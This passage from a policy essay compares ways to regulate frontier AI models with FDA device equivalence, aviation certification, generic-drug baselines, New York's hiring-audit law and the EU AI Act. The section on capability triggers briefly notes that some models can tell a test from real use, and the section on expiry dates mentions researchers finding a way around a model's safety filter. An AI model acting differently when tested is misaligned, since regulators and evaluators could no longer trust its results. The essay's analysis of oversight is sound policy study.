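*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. The scale runs from "white box" programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves. Most software would escape federal scrutiny. For the most opaque and dangerous kinds, the agency could set performance standards or require approval before use, perhaps with conditions, such as approving a driving system only for highways. Tutt rejected dividing regulation among existing agencies or leaving it to the states, which he thought would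 produce a "checkerboard" of standards.

Tutt's scale measures complexity better than harm. A simple formula that wrongly cuts off benefits can do more damage than an inscrutable program that recommends films. His examples of performance standards are also all for systems with a single use: driving, trading stocks or screening job applicants.

In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider approval regulation, in which a government license depends on the results of required experiments. They doubt that simply copying the FDA would work for general-purpose models. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms, risks can spread from one place to another, and many companies share the work of building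 and deploying a model. They recommend learning from other AI rules and improving the tests. Of these problems, the difficulty of defining the product matters most for equivalence claims, because a regulator that can't define where one model ends and the next begins can't easily reject a claim that a new model is the same as the old one.

*Certified Safe* describes a process in more detail, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft:

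1. A company that plans to train a model above a compute threshold applies for permission, with estimates of the model's capabilities and a description of its security.
2. The regulator monitors the training. It writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
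4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the company may deploy it and which safeguards it must keep.

The proposal acknowledges five obstacles. A company might deploy a model without permission, for instance for internal use. The list of requirements might be incomplete, the experiments might not prove what they are supposed to, compute might be a poor way to identify dangerous models, and the process might slow American companies too much. The list and the experiments look like the hardest problems. Aircraft engineers know what loads a wing must bear, but nobody has a comparable list for a frontier model.

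*Certified Safe* calls the aviation process remarkably successful because only two people had died in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in a plane the FAA had certified. An approval process still depends on what the company tells each reviewer.

Kim would start with two changes to device law. An AI device could claim a predicate only if it performed at least as well as the predicate on recently collected data that its developer had not used in training. The FDA could also refuse a device that can do more than its stated use. The requirement for new data would have helped with MammoSightAI, whose scores came from different cases than its predicate's. The power to refuse would be hard to apply to products built on a general-purpose language model, because nearly all of them can do more than their labels say.

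A bigger change would be to regulate medical AI as drugs. Kim argues that drugs are medicine's original "black box", since often nobody can trace everything a drug does in the body and only testing shows whether it works. The drawbacks he lists are that the FDA's drug center would have to hire AI experts, responsibility for software would be split between two centers, and a new application for every update would be slow.

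In the long term, he would prefer a new FDA center for medical AI, which could maintain test data and develop benchmarks. He concedes that the agency's 2025 staff cuts make this a low priority. A new center would also have to apply the existing equivalence test unless Congress changed it. The FDA met a similar limit when it ran a pilot that gave nine companies a streamlined route, based partly on their record of quality and safety. At the end of the pilot, the agency conceded that it lacked the legal authority for such a program.

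### The American debate in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would work, and whether it was really voluntary. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) then reported that cheaper open models would be exempt. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared in September.

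The exemption is reasonable if cheap open models are no more capable than models already in wide use, but that is also an equivalence claim that someone should test. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake would be harder to correct than with a closed model.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI rules based on capability, with independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing agency to senators in 2023. A leading company may sincerely want such rules, and it may also expect to comply with them more easily than its competitors.

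The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, a private body that US brokerage firms belong to and fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could probably pay enough to hire people who understand the models. But AI Now worries that even the FDA depends too much on fees from the companies it reviews, and that concern would be greater for a body made up of those companies.

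*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes much more government control. Federal scientists would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, like those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, and each level would require particular safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The voluntary White House accord of September also includes some outside checks. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should not accept AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

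### Fixed baselines and capability triggers

A regulator can prevent gradual drift by comparing every new product with the same baseline instead of with the last version. The FDA already does this for generic drugs. A generic's maker must show that the body absorbs it about as well as a reference product, usually the original brand, so a generic can't drift far from the original by copying another generic. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. Davit and colleagues (2009) reviewed 2,070 such studies and found that the total amount absorbed differed by less than 4% on average.

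Tutt proposed a fixed baseline for self-driving cars: the accident record of ordinary vehicles in 2012. With 95% confidence, a self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the cars had no fatal accidents at all, the distance needed to prove this would be

3.0 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million ≈ 265 million miles

where 3.0 comes from the 5% chance of seeing no accidents by luck. One fatal accident would raise the distance to about 420 million miles. A fixed baseline can therefore be clear but very expensive to test against when the harm is rare.

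No single number describes the danger of a frontier model, but a regulator could require a developer to compare each new model, on the same tests, with the last one that outside evaluators fully assessed. Under the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" provision, a developer can instead compare models in a series of small steps. With a fixed baseline, small gains would soon add up to a visible difference, and the developer would have to arrange a full assessment.

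The trigger for that assessment could also be a measured capability, such as completing a particular kind of cyberattack. Anthropic used a trigger like this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but the company could no longer rule it out. Treating an uncertain result as positive is sensible. The weakness is that Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. A less careful company could search less thoroughly for the capability, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. Training compute is a cruder measure but harder to get wrong, so it remains useful for deciding which models must be tested.

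### Access to the older product's data

In the EU, a medical device maker can claim equivalence to another device in order to rely on that device's clinical data instead of running its own study. The maker's own device must still go through the assessment for its class. EU law makes these claims harder because they depend on how much the maker knows about the other device.

The maker must demonstrate technical, biological and clinical equivalence. It must also have "sufficient levels of access" to the other device's data, a requirement quoted in Johner Institute's *MDCG 2020-5*. NeuroCareAI would have had difficulty meeting this requirement because it could only assume how its rival's algorithm differed from its own.

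The law is stricter for implants and Class III devices. According to guidance from the EU's device regulators, the MDCG (2023), a maker relying on a competitor's device needs a contract that gives it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation. The competitor's original clinical evaluation must also have met the current rules. Few companies want to give a rival that much information. According to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, the requirement effectively ended equivalence claims for these devices, except where one company made both products or had such a contract.

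In December 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the contract in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025). Mondaq expects makers to be able to use equivalence more widely. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* disagrees, because makers would still have to show sufficient access to the data. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, warned that simplification must not endanger patients and attached examples of devices approved by equivalence.

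The access rule suits frontier models well. Developers mostly compare a model with an earlier one of their own, so they already have the data and wouldn't need a contract. A regulator could require them to keep the older model available and give evaluators access to both, so that evaluators could repeat the comparison.

### When companies decide whether they are covered

Strict rules for equivalence have no effect on a company that decides the law doesn't cover its product. Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, companies can make that decision without telling anyone.

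The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. Mayuga (2025), who then headed the city agency that enforces it, told the City Council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. The same software could therefore need an audit at one employer but not at another.

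For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 students to search for the required documents as a job applicant would. In fall 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

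These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may have hidden the report so well that the students missed it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that complied but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

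The published results were also suspiciously good. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in related interviews, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish it. Publishing bad results could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while breaking the city's law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day.

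In December 2025 the state comptroller audited the city's enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right agency.

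*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers bias audits, reports the city's reply that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. All 32 companies in the review had published an audit. Neither the city nor the comptroller systematically checked the employers that had decided they weren't covered, though any evasion would most likely be among them.

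The EU's AI Act also lets companies decide, but it makes them keep a record. The Act treats AI for certain purposes, including recruitment, as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system with one of these purposes is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
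- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review
- prepare material for an assessment

A program that converts résumés to a common format would probably qualify for the exception, but one that ranks applicants by predicted performance would not, because the exception never covers software that profiles people.

The provider must document its reasons before sale and show them to the authorities on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how often providers will use the exception or how well they will justify it. A provider that decides its product's purpose isn't on the list at all still leaves no record of that decision.

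A similar filing would be easy to require for frontier models, because few companies can afford to train them. Each large developer could file a short statement for every new model, including those it considers exempt, listing the training compute, any exemption claimed and the test results that support it. Failing to file would then be a violation. If the statements were published without details that would help attackers, outsiders could challenge claims such as OpenAI's that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

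### Outside auditors and expiry dates

Outside auditors are useful only if they are free to report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

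The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Assessing frontier models would also be harder than measuring smoke. Still, the experiment is good evidence against letting developers choose and pay their assessors without any check on the results.

Review also requires enough auditors. In the EU, organizations called notified bodies check most medical devices before sale. When stricter device rules took effect in 2021, older certificates were due to expire and makers had to have their products reassessed. The notified bodies couldn't handle the work, and A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that the EU extended the deadlines several times.

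This is also the best available evidence on making old predicates expire. An expiry date forces someone to review an old product again, but if too few reviewers are available, the regulator must either remove useful products from the market or postpone the date. Expiry also wouldn't stop drift along a chain of recent predicates.

For frontier models, the expiry date of a reference model should depend on evidence as well as age. Suppose a developer relied on a filter to stop a reference model from answering dangerous questions, and researchers then found a reliable way around the filter. The reference model would stop being a sound basis for comparison that day, even if it was only three months old.

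### The case against stricter review

Delay can also harm people. Kim says the FDA now considers it a safety concern when a patient can't get a potentially life-saving treatment. A 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half in the years after a 1962 US law required proof that drugs work. Later research found declines in other countries too, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

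AI develops much faster than medicine, so a frontier model that waited about a year, as AI devices typically do for De Novo review, would be well behind its competitors by its release. The delay could also keep people using an older, less reliable model while a safer one awaited review. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes among the critics, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that could cause the United States to lose its lead.

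Europe's experience with devices gives these objections some support. An official evaluation found that the stricter rules had caused unnecessary costs, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients (summarized in Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The Commission estimates that its proposed changes would save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). But the evaluation also found that the rules were strengthening safety and transparency, according to a UK government memorandum. Some of the €3.3 billion may therefore be paying for useful checks.

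Strict review can also protect large companies from competition. A hypothetical $20 million review would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.2% of its revenue, but one with $50 million in sales 40%. Even AI Now, which is sympathetic to regulation, calls the FDA a clear example of rules that hinder competition. Training a frontier model already costs far more than most start-ups can raise, so the concern is smaller for these models as long as a high threshold exempts small developers. It would grow if computing got cheaper and the threshold stayed the same.

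The regulator may also lack the skill to review frontier models. It would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies, and New York's experience suggests that an agency can review technical documents badly when it doesn't consult experts. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency?* warns of "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork without becoming safer. An approval based on a poor review could be worse than none if customers trusted it and the developer used it as a defense in court.

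These objections apply much more to licensing than to the less burdensome safeguards. Filing an equivalence claim with its test results would take a developer days rather than months. A small agency could read the filings of a few companies and learn from them before Congress decided whether to let it block releases. Without that power, though, the agency could do little if a company filed an honest statement about a dangerous model and then released the model anyway.
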